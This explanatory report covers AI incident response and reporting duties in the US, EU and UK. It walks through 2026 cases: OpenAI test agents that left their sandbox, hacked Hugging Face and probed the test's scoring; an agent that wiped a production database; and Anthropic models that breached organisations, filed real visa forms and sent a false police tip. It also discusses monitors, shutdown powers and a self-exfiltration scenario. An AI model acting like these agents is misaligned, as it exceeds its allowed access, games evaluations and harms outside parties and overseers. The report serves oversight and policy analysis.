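# Who would act first after a sudden AI incident in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom

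## What counts as an AI incident and what a first responder has to do

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system causes harm, acts outside its instructions, is stolen or leaked, or turns out to have a dangerous capability. The system's developer, the company that trained it, usually responds first. The response may then pass to a security agency, a testing institute, a regulator or a court. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom each divide the response among different offices, and the rules those offices work under were still changing in early December 2026.

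Much of the concern is about frontier models (the most capable general AI models at a given time) and agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own). An agent can run programs, send messages, log in to accounts and spend money, so its mistakes may take effect before anyone has seen them, whereas a chatbot leaves it to a person to act on its answers.

### Four kinds of incident

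Harm already done is the easiest kind to recognise. In May 2026 an agent at PocketOS, a company that supplies software to automotive businesses, ran into mismatched login credentials during a routine task and deleted the whole production database along with its backups. The chief executive said that the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking a user first, according to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*

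An agent may also act outside its instructions without breaking anything. On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, and no one noticed for 72 days. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a critical piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, describes the case. The problem in such a case is that the system took a significant action its operator had not asked for, whatever the result.

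Stolen or leaked model weights are a different problem. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run it. Suppose an intruder copies them from a developer's servers and runs the model on rented machines abroad. No one has been harmed yet, and the developer's own service runs as before, but the developer can no longer switch off the stolen copy or keep its safeguards in place.

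A dangerous capability finding is evidence that a model could do serious harm, before any harm has occurred. For example, a test some weeks before release might show that a model can give a novice workable instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. With no victim or intruder, people may disagree about whether anything has happened. Developers publish thresholds at which they promise to take extra precautions, but *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that these thresholds differ substantially between developers and that there is no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one.

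The kinds overlap. The PocketOS agent, for example, did damage and quite possibly also went beyond what its owner wanted. The distinction matters because laws and official guidance treat the kinds differently. The EU AI Act uses the term "serious incident" for a malfunction that leads to death, serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights, so the term does not cover a worrying test result. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical guidance for government and industry. Its bulletin of 2 November 2026, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, separates attacks that target AI systems from harms that arise through misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. NIST is considering a part for each when it revises its main guide to incident response, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Theft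 of weights would fit the first part and the PocketOS incident the second. A dangerous capability finding does not clearly fit either, since nobody has attacked the system and nothing has gone wrong with it.

### Five tasks

"Acting first" can mean learning of the event, checking it, ordering a stop, containing the damage on affected systems, or warning others. A scenario from Mengesha and colleagues illustrates the differences. In it, an unreleased frontier model copies itself out of its developer's systems and onto rented cloud computers. They ask who would detect this, which agency would be responsible for handling it, and what legal powers would be needed to end it.

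The developer is best placed to learn of an AI's escape because it holds the logs. If its monitors miss the escape, the cloud company may notice a customer's heavy usage, or a victim may notice a break-in, without either knowing that an AI is responsible. Ordinary security tools monitor networks, machines and user accounts. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that these tools may not capture an agent's unauthorised actions or a change in a model's behaviour, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

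Checking means establishing whether an AI model is behind the activity, which model it is, and what it can do. A victim's security staff can confirm the break-in but have no access to the model. A government testing institute may have the people to examine the model, but it cannot begin until somebody tells it about the incident. Workshop participants added that an AI system may produce different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators who rerun the events may not see them again. They depend on whatever records the developer kept.

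After a finding is confirmed, someone still has to stop the escaped copy. The developer can shut down its own servers, but in this scenario the copy runs on a cloud company's. The cloud company can close the account once it knows which one the copy is using. To force the company to act, a government would need a law that covers it. Mengesha and colleagues give access to computing providers and mandated shutdown as examples of the powers such a law could grant.

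Containment continues after the model has stopped running. The model may have stolen passwords or left behind programs that reopen a connection later, and only the owners of the affected systems can change the passwords and rebuild the machines. Disconnecting one computer from the network, the usual first step in computer security, may not contain an agent with access to many tools and connected services. Participants in the NIST workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, which is a reason to have shutdown mechanisms that work without waiting for a person or an agency.

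To warn others, a responder must know who else is exposed and be allowed to tell them what happened. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, regularly issues such warnings. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* describes an alert of 30 November 2026, in which CISA told organisations that attackers were using AI agents against federal, state and local governments and infrastructure operators, and advised them on how to reduce their exposure. CISA could write that alert because it had already responded to many such attacks. Before it could warn anyone about an event inside a developer's laboratory, it would have to hear from the developer.

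A handoff is a point at which one body must pass information or responsibility to another, and a response can fail at any handoff. To gauge how much a response depends on every part working, Mengesha and colleagues listed 65 capabilities a government might need in an AI crisis, rated 13 of them against a set of scenarios, and judged whether each of the 13 could be replaced. Some of the scenarios involve loss of control, which *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. In those scenarios, up to 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so the lack of any one of them would defeat the whole response. Scenarios that combined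 AI with biological threats had few indispensable capabilities. The team also judged existing institutions better able to improvise in biological and cyber emergencies than in a loss of control.

These numbers are weak evidence, because the team did the rating itself, with no more than two ratings for each capability, and presents the results as an illustration of its method. Even without the ratings, the contrast is plausible, because a cyberattack that uses AI is still a cyberattack, and governments already have offices that handle cyberattacks.

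### Power, ability and voluntary arrangements

Legal power is the right to make a company act, such as by handing over records, withdrawing a product or halting an export, with a penalty if it refuses. Technical ability is the staff, computers and access that a task requires. A voluntary arrangement can provide access without legal power. For example, a developer can agree to let an institute test its model but remain free to decline next time.

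An office may have one of these and lack another. A developer has more ability than any government to stop its own model, but no authority over a stranger who runs a stolen copy. CISA can warn the whole country, but in November 2026 only federal civilian agencies had a general duty to report cyber incidents to it, and it encouraged everyone else to report voluntarily, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Voluntary arrangements are useful in the first hours because a telephone call is quicker than a legal order. They are weakest when cooperating would go against the developer's interests. Mengesha and colleagues argue that commercial pressure to keep pace with rivals tends to override voluntary restraint.

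The main AI testing body in the United States is CAISI, which is part of NIST in the Commerce Department and was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence service, has its own AI security centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also in the Commerce Department, runs export controls and can tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence for a specific export. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and competition law, and the Justice Department prosecutes federal crimes. The Director of National Intelligence chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI that dates from 4 October 2026.

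The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is its nearest British counterpart in subject matter, but it is a government testing body without statutory powers.

### The US key practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It sets out ten voluntary practices for developers to follow when an AI agent goes wrong. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

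In the full title's phrase "Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation", "Super Intelligence" means artificial intelligence, though in older writing on AI, superintelligence means a mind far beyond the human level. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent executive order directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI) in official communications and non-statutory documents. A Russian technology news report, *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), gives the order's number as 14434. An "SI agent" is therefore an AI agent. CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On 14 May 2026, the slides for NIST's workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, still used the old name and term.

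Under the central definition, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise policies, controls or security measures the operator put in place to mark the limits of the task or to keep humans in oversight. The policies may be explicit or implicit, such as an unwritten expectation that an agent will leave backups alone. The event can occur during development, testing or use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, so the threshold is far lower than RAND's for loss of control. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

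The agencies compare this with the definition of a cybersecurity incident in US law, which covers events that jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system, or that violate laws, security policies or acceptable-use policies. A control incident differs in that the AI system is its source, whereas a cybersecurity incident targets a system or its information. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network unasked. An agent that evades its operator's controls may well also meet the legal definition by violating a security or acceptable-use policy. But an agent might also move machinery, contact outsiders or carry out financial transactions without authorisation, and a team that looks only for intruders could miss all of these.

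An action is "uninstructed" here if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. The agencies therefore treat behaviour as instructed if it results from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the agent reads and obeys. They also treat it as instructed if it comes from a backdoor, a hidden trigger for misbehaviour that somebody deliberately built into the model. The attacks in CISA's alert of 30 November would also fall outside the definition, because criminals were directing the agents.

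The exclusion sensibly separates agents that stray from their task from agents that someone has hijacked, since cybersecurity procedures already deal with attackers. But it is hard to apply in the first hours of a response, because the owner of a damaged system cannot tell from the damage which of the two happened, and the agent's operator holds most of the evidence that would settle the question. The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar counts the exclusion among the document's blind spots and objects that the practices serve laboratories and neglect victims, although about half of the roughly 30 events that developers disclosed between July and October 2026 reached an outside party. The complaint is partly fair. The agencies do want developers to open channels for reports from affected outsiders and to notify those whose systems an agent has compromised, but they give the outsiders themselves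 little they can use.

The ten practices fall into five stages:

| Stage | Key practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; readiness of staff and organisation |
| Detect | Monitoring for unexpected activity; testing and securing the monitors |
| Respond | Collecting and analysing evidence; shutting down undesired activity |
| Recover | Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume |
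| Report | Coordinating with affected parties; notifying government; informing the public |

To prepare, a developer should give each agent only the access its task requires, restrict its network connections to an approved list where possible, and build a way to block or terminate it quickly. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in the setup. Each organisation should also set its own criteria for judging an incident's severity. The agencies have postponed work on incident severity scores, and until a common scale exists, two developers may grade the same event differently.

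The later stages, as summarised by Frances Green of the law firm Epstein Becker Green in the National Law Review, go further beyond ordinary computer security. Developers should monitor the model's reasoning and outputs as well as the machines it runs on, and allow for the possibility that those outputs contain attacks on the monitoring software. When something goes wrong, they should shut down the affected runs automatically, pause similar agents, revoke any credentials the agents reached, and preserve the weights and logs for investigators. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family than the one under suspicion should cross-check them. Before restarting, developers should confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. If the incident happened during training, a careless recovery could reinforce the behaviour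 that caused it, or teach the model to misbehave in ways that are harder to detect.

Reporting continues throughout the process and goes to several bodies. Developers should first meet any legal duties that apply, including reports to CISA and law enforcement. After that, the agencies invite them to share details of control incidents and near-misses with CAISI and the NSA's AI security centre. These last two offices have the most interest in why an agent misbehaved, but they rely on voluntary reports.

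Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for the closed environments in which developers test their models. The document creates no duty to report, no power to order a shutdown and no penalty. But Green expects courts and contracting parties to treat its practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct, so a developer that ignores them might break no law and still have to justify its conduct in a later lawsuit.

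## Who acted first in the incidents of 2026

In the AI incidents that became public in 2026, a victim, a developer or an outside researcher usually acted before any government office did. Officials tended to hear of an incident from one of them, sometimes months after it happened.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The best documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 8 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability began to reach the internet from a closed test environment, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the computers that run Hugging Face's live service. In its August technical report, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets there, obtained passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging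 Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to relate to the test.

Hugging Face, the victim, acted first. Its monitoring, which uses AI to sort real alerts from noise, flagged the intrusion. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July, a date the blogger Dubach takes from Hugging Face's own timeline. It disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By then it had fixed the vulnerability, rebuilt the affected machines, begun replacing its credentials and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

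Hugging Face also did much of the investigation. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack log with commercial AI models, but safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then switched to a freely downloadable model on their own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. They could tell that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not which model it used or who was running it. For several days, anyone in government who read the notice would have had no way to know whether the attack was the work of a criminal or a foreign state, or the result of a laboratory accident.

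OpenAI could have found out much earlier. Around 26 May, one of its internal teams saw agents exchanging messages on an improvised message board and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a test of hacking skills, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After a second alert on 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software server. They took the server offline, and on 6 July they reported the flaw in its software to the maker, JFrog. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

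OpenAI concedes that its incident-response leaders did not understand at the time that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. This handoff within a single company failed 14 days before the break-in, counting from the alert of 27 June. The 5 July discovery would very probably count as a control incident under the definition US agencies published in October, but no such guidance existed in July.

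On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's notice, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's own monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on its internal systems. Responders began to stop the test runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found OpenAI's server name in its own investigation. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* (2026).

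The two accounts of the discovery do not fully agree. OpenAI's public notice (2026) credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. Reuters' sources, in The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, said that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face had gone public. Reuters could not establish what had prompted staff to search the logs. OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" without describing any. Both accounts may be largely right. OpenAI says its tool raised the alert, but linking that alert to the break-in required evidence that only the victim had.

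Even then, OpenAI was slow to stop the model. It had shut down the work involving that family of models by 23 July and ended all training and use of the model on 25 July. It found and shut down another version on 29 July, nine days after it had identified its agents as the likely attackers. These shutdowns all took place on computers that OpenAI controlled.

Several authorities knew of the case early, but it is unclear what they did. Reuters' sources said that Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI made contact. The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether it had opened an investigation. Hugging Face's chief executive said on 21 July that he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, and The Record could not tell whether the company would withdraw its complaint. European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI had informed them before its announcement,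 according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

The first public reactions in Washington were comments. On 22 July, Representative Jay Obernolte said that the hack showed the need to fund the federal body that assesses frontier models (Whitford, 2026, *Hugging Face hack shows need for strong US AI testing body*). On 31 July, 18 days after the attack had ended, the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, in a letter posted by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). The FBI may have acted sooner without announcing it.

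When the letter went out, outside investigators were already at OpenAI at the company's invitation. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, had sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research on 29 July. They spent six days there over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, estimated that roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In its first public explanation, in July, OpenAI had said that the models were trying to get the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked.

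METR's report is the nearest thing to an independent check on this case, but it does not cover how OpenAI detected and investigated the incident, which matters most for the timeline. The dates of the internal alerts therefore rest on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI chose the period under review and could remove non-public information, though METR was satisfied that the removals hid nothing important to its conclusions. METR stands by its findings, but admitted that concern about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders affected some of its drafting decisions.

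### Anthropic's test models

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests. A configuration mistake had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the tests dated back to April and that a harmful software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. The public notice came at least 91 days after the earliest test.

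Anthropic, like OpenAI, told the European Commission before telling the public. Officials said on 31 July that they were in contact with both companies and would see whether a more formal follow-up was needed. Stegmüller reports in *Hugging-Face-Hack* that the Commission's AI Office has also asked both for detailed information. The office began enforcing the AI Act only on 2 August, so in July it had to rely mostly on the companies' willingness to talk.

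The visa case did less damage but took longer to become public. An Anthropic test model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). It filed one visa application in May and 19 in August. Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October and published a report the next day without naming the systems affected, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The department said that it had processed none of the applications and that its systems had not been compromised.

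The department heard about the May application 130 to 160 days after it arrived, and about the August ones after 38 to 68 days, although the applications had been in its own system all that time. The delays are ranges because Aydogan gives only the months of the filings. An incomplete form sent by a machine presumably looks much like one sent by a careless person, so a public agency has little reason to suspect a machine. The first official response came on 9 October, when the White House's Super Intelligence Force called for immediate disclosure of such incidents.

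In a similar case, the false tip to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days. Hoefer adds that Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the police in early October, and that the police criticised the delay. The case became public on 9 October, so Anthropic must have notified the police within about 11 days of detecting the tip.

The Hugging Face incident, like the Philadelphia one, took much longer to notice than to tell others about. OpenAI's decisive alert came eight days after the break-in began, but the company contacted the victim within a day of that alert and told the public within two. A reporting deadline that starts when a developer learns of an incident would have saved very little time in either case. It would also be debatable whether OpenAI "learned" of its incident on 5 July, when it found that agents had taken over one of its servers, or on 20 July, when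 it found the link to Hugging Face.

### Incidents that outsiders found

Some incidents came to light only because people with no official role looked for them. OpenAI's agents carried out malicious activity on RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees realised this only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, had found it (The Straits Times, *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, September). A Commission spokesperson said in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal incident report.

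According to the same Reuters report, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence in September that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and sent unusual files to Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May, almost two months before the break-in. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought it looked like an attempt to map the network for weaknesses, though they saw no sign of a breach. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event and had privately notified Hugging Face of what Wiedermann-Moeller found. OpenAI's August report does describe an agent using an exposed Hugging Face login that day, but the researchers object that the probing went further than OpenAI had described.

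OpenAI's notice of 21 July covered only Hugging Face. A week later the company added four accounts at four other services, and the August report included warnings from May. An official who had relied on the first notice would have underestimated how long the trouble had lasted and how many outsiders it affected. Reuters reported on 12 November, in an article carried by CNA, that developers often disclosed such escapes weeks or months afterwards, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

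Australia's government had to wait as well. It learned on 10 September about an incident that had occurred 84 days earlier, on 18 June, and involved the online portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

Incidents involving models from Meta and Google occurred at Irregular, a firm that tests AI models. When an outside firm tests a model, it may see the first evidence of an incident and must pass it to the developer before the developer can stop the model elsewhere or warn anyone. Either company might also assume that the other has told the authorities.

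### The delays side by side

The table counts delays from the start of each event. A dash marks an undated step.

| Incident | Event | Discovery | First notice to a government | First public notice | Earliest known official step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 11–13 July | By 13 July, victim (2 days); 20 July, OpenAI (9 days) | By 16 July, US law enforcement (5 days at most) | 16 July (5 days) | 31 July, letter from House subcommittee (20 days) |
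| Three organisations breached by Anthropic models | From April | – | By 30 July, European Commission | 30 July (91–120 days) | By 31 July, Commission in contact with Anthropic |
| Visa application in May | May | – | 8 October, State Department (130–160 days) | 9 October (131–161 days) | 9 October, White House task force statement |
| Visa applications in August | August | – | 8 October, State Department (38–68 days) | 9 October (39–69 days) | 9 October, White House task force statement |
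| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Late September, Anthropic (72 days) | Early October, police | 9 October (83 days) | – |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | – | 10 September (84 days) | – | – |

The Hugging Face incident is the only one in the table in which a victim is known to have raised the alarm, and it became public by far the fastest. Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security staff and AI tools, and the agents were breaking into its servers. A police department that receives a false tip has no intrusion to detect. If agents mostly do things that look like ordinary use, such as filling in forms or sending messages, victims will seldom be the first to notice, and detection will depend heavily on the developer's monitoring.

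### Where authorities did come first

In two exceptions to this pattern, a government body was dealing with a dangerous capability before any harm was done and did not have to wait for someone else to notice an agent misbehaving. The US government's order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 restricted the models because of what they might do. UK AISI's test runs had shown that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were getting better at long cyber operations, a finding OpenAI cited when it announced the Hugging Face incident.

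The European Commission learned of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents before the public did, but it was not early to act on them. In the OpenAI incident, Hugging Face had contained the break-in before OpenAI had anything to tell the Commission.

Authorities may have been late partly because nobody was clearly required to tell them. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, because most of their reporting categories require serious physical harm or enormous financial damage. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that EU law did require OpenAI to report it. But a legal duty would not have helped with cases that the developer itself had missed.

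The evidence is biased because the table includes only incidents that someone chose to disclose or that a persistent outsider uncovered, and because most of the dates come from the companies whose conduct is in question. The table would omit any incident that the FBI or an intelligence agency stopped quietly in 2026, and any that nobody has noticed yet. It also covers only a few of the roughly 30 events that developers disclosed between July and October, and the slower or more embarrassing ones may well be harder to date.

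The harm was modest, which probably explains some of the calm official response. Schneier said that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. If the agents had shut down a hospital, emergency services would have been involved within minutes, whoever was responsible. OpenAI and Anthropic also controlled the systems involved, so they could act once they knew what their models were doing. They would not have had that control over a stolen model. OpenAI shut its agents down, and Anthropic told the White House task force that the activity had stopped.

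## Telling the US government: which reports are required and who receives them

A developer whose AI agent breaks into someone else's computers has no general federal duty to tell the government. No federal law or regulation requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo on US and Chinese AI policy in autumn 2026. States impose the binding duties, and California's has applied since January 2026. The White House nevertheless insists that reporting is compulsory, but its task force is still working out how companies should report.

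### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the FTC; Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. CISA, the agency that already collects cyber incident reports, had no visible role in the force when it began, Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*.

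The task force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. That gave it 120 days to send Trump its recommendations, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), so they should be due on 12 February 2027. They are to cover AI risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible costs of too much regulation. The task force commissioned the president's science advisers to carry out a separate study of AI risk.

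According to media accounts summarised by the Hindustan Times, the charter proposes that the task force examine whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

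### The October statement and its legal force

Six days before it adopted the charter, the task force spoke as if the duty already existed. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that a test model had filed visa applications on a real government website, the task force's leaders said that notifying the government and repairing the harm were not optional and were a matter of national security. They expected companies to report at once, help the organisations affected and cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, according to RMF24's Polish report, *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. They warned that late notice and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated" but named no penalty or means of enforcement, as Aydogan reported.

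Such a statement creates no legal duty by itself. Federal officials can bind a private company only with a power that comes from Congress or the Constitution, and Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority. Even an agency with the power to make rules must usually publish a proposal and take comments before a new rule binds anyone, and the task force did neither.

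On 17 October Clayton cited the visa applications as a reason why the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). This suggests that the task force's leaders did not think the statement of 9 October had already made reporting mandatory. By mid-November the administration had still not announced a reporting requirement, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

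The statement still carries some practical weight because the people who issued it can put pressure on companies in other ways. Michael has threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. Kupor wants to apply existing civil and criminal law through the Justice Department, the FTC and the financial regulator. Lawyers quoted in general terms in The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the 'Super Intelligence' task force will push AI* doubt that this will be easy, since lawmakers did not write product liability and anti-hacking laws with AI models in mind. A large developer that depends on federal goodwill would probably report anyway, but a smaller one, or one that expected nobody to find out, would have less reason to.

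### Michael's reporting process

Developers also had no set procedure to follow on 9 October. On 15 October the task force assigned Michael to design one. His system is supposed to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and similar problems.

Michael told the task force on 12 November about progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Eight days earlier, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*, he had promised that "in the next week or two" the task force would publish all the laws and regulations that apply to AI laboratories. Such a list would help developers find their existing duties but could not add new ones.

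Until Michael's process is ready, the clearest federal instructions are the voluntary key practices of October, which point developers to CAISI and the NSA. Michael works in neither office, and it is unclear whether a report to CAISI would satisfy the task force.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page voluntary agreement that Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding", according to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Under the accord, companies run technical controls on their models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent committee of the board receives the results. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*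 (2026) adds that the controls should prevent models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems, as happened in the summer.

On 3 December the signatories and the task force set deadlines for this work. The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will put the controls in place. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

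None of these dates is a deadline for telling the government about an incident. As Delo observes, the accord does not require companies to notify regulators. Each company chooses its own auditor and the results go to the board, so a developer could keep every promise in the accord without any official learning that its agent had broken into someone else's server. Kupor has suggested that officials should be able to verify compliance themselves. "We're not just going to sit around and wait," he said in an interview that MeriTalk reported. The accord leaves room for its promises to become law later, but for now it gives the government no right to see an auditor's findings.

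### What the states require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", which the act defines as any of these four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
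- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

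A developer must ordinarily report an incident within 15 days of discovering it to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. The law does not name one office for these urgent reports, so the developer must decide whom to call during the emergency.

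Members of the public may also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. An outside researcher who finds traces of an escaped agent could therefore file a report, provided the event is serious enough to meet the definition. The act allows the office to pass reports to the federal government but does not require it to, so a report that reaches the state within the deadline could reach the federal government much later, or never.

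SB 53 also gives the state some information about dangers that have not yet caused an incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. A summary might therefore include a dangerous capability finding that is not an incident under the act, but the state could wait three months to receive it, which is a long time if the finding is urgent.

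The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million from these large developers for each violation, including a failure to report. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the act's penalty does not apply to them. For the biggest companies, $1 million is a trivial sum, and the publicity of a lawsuit would probably worry them more.

New York's RAISE Act sets a deadline of 72 hours, much shorter than California's 15 days. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's summary of the new requirements. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said the 72 hours would start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred. It also said that developers would report to the state, which would have a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. The announced penalties were up to $1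 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company could delay the start of the 72 hours by investigating slowly, so the difference between the two states' deadlines may be smaller in practice.

Illinois's SB 315 has its own incident-reporting categories and goes further than the other two laws on outside checks, requiring annual independent audits of compliance from 2028. Most of the categories in all three states set the high thresholds of harm that Arnold and Llerena described, so the laws would produce reports of disasters and a few warning signs but miss most of what happened in 2026.

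### Federal attempts to override the states

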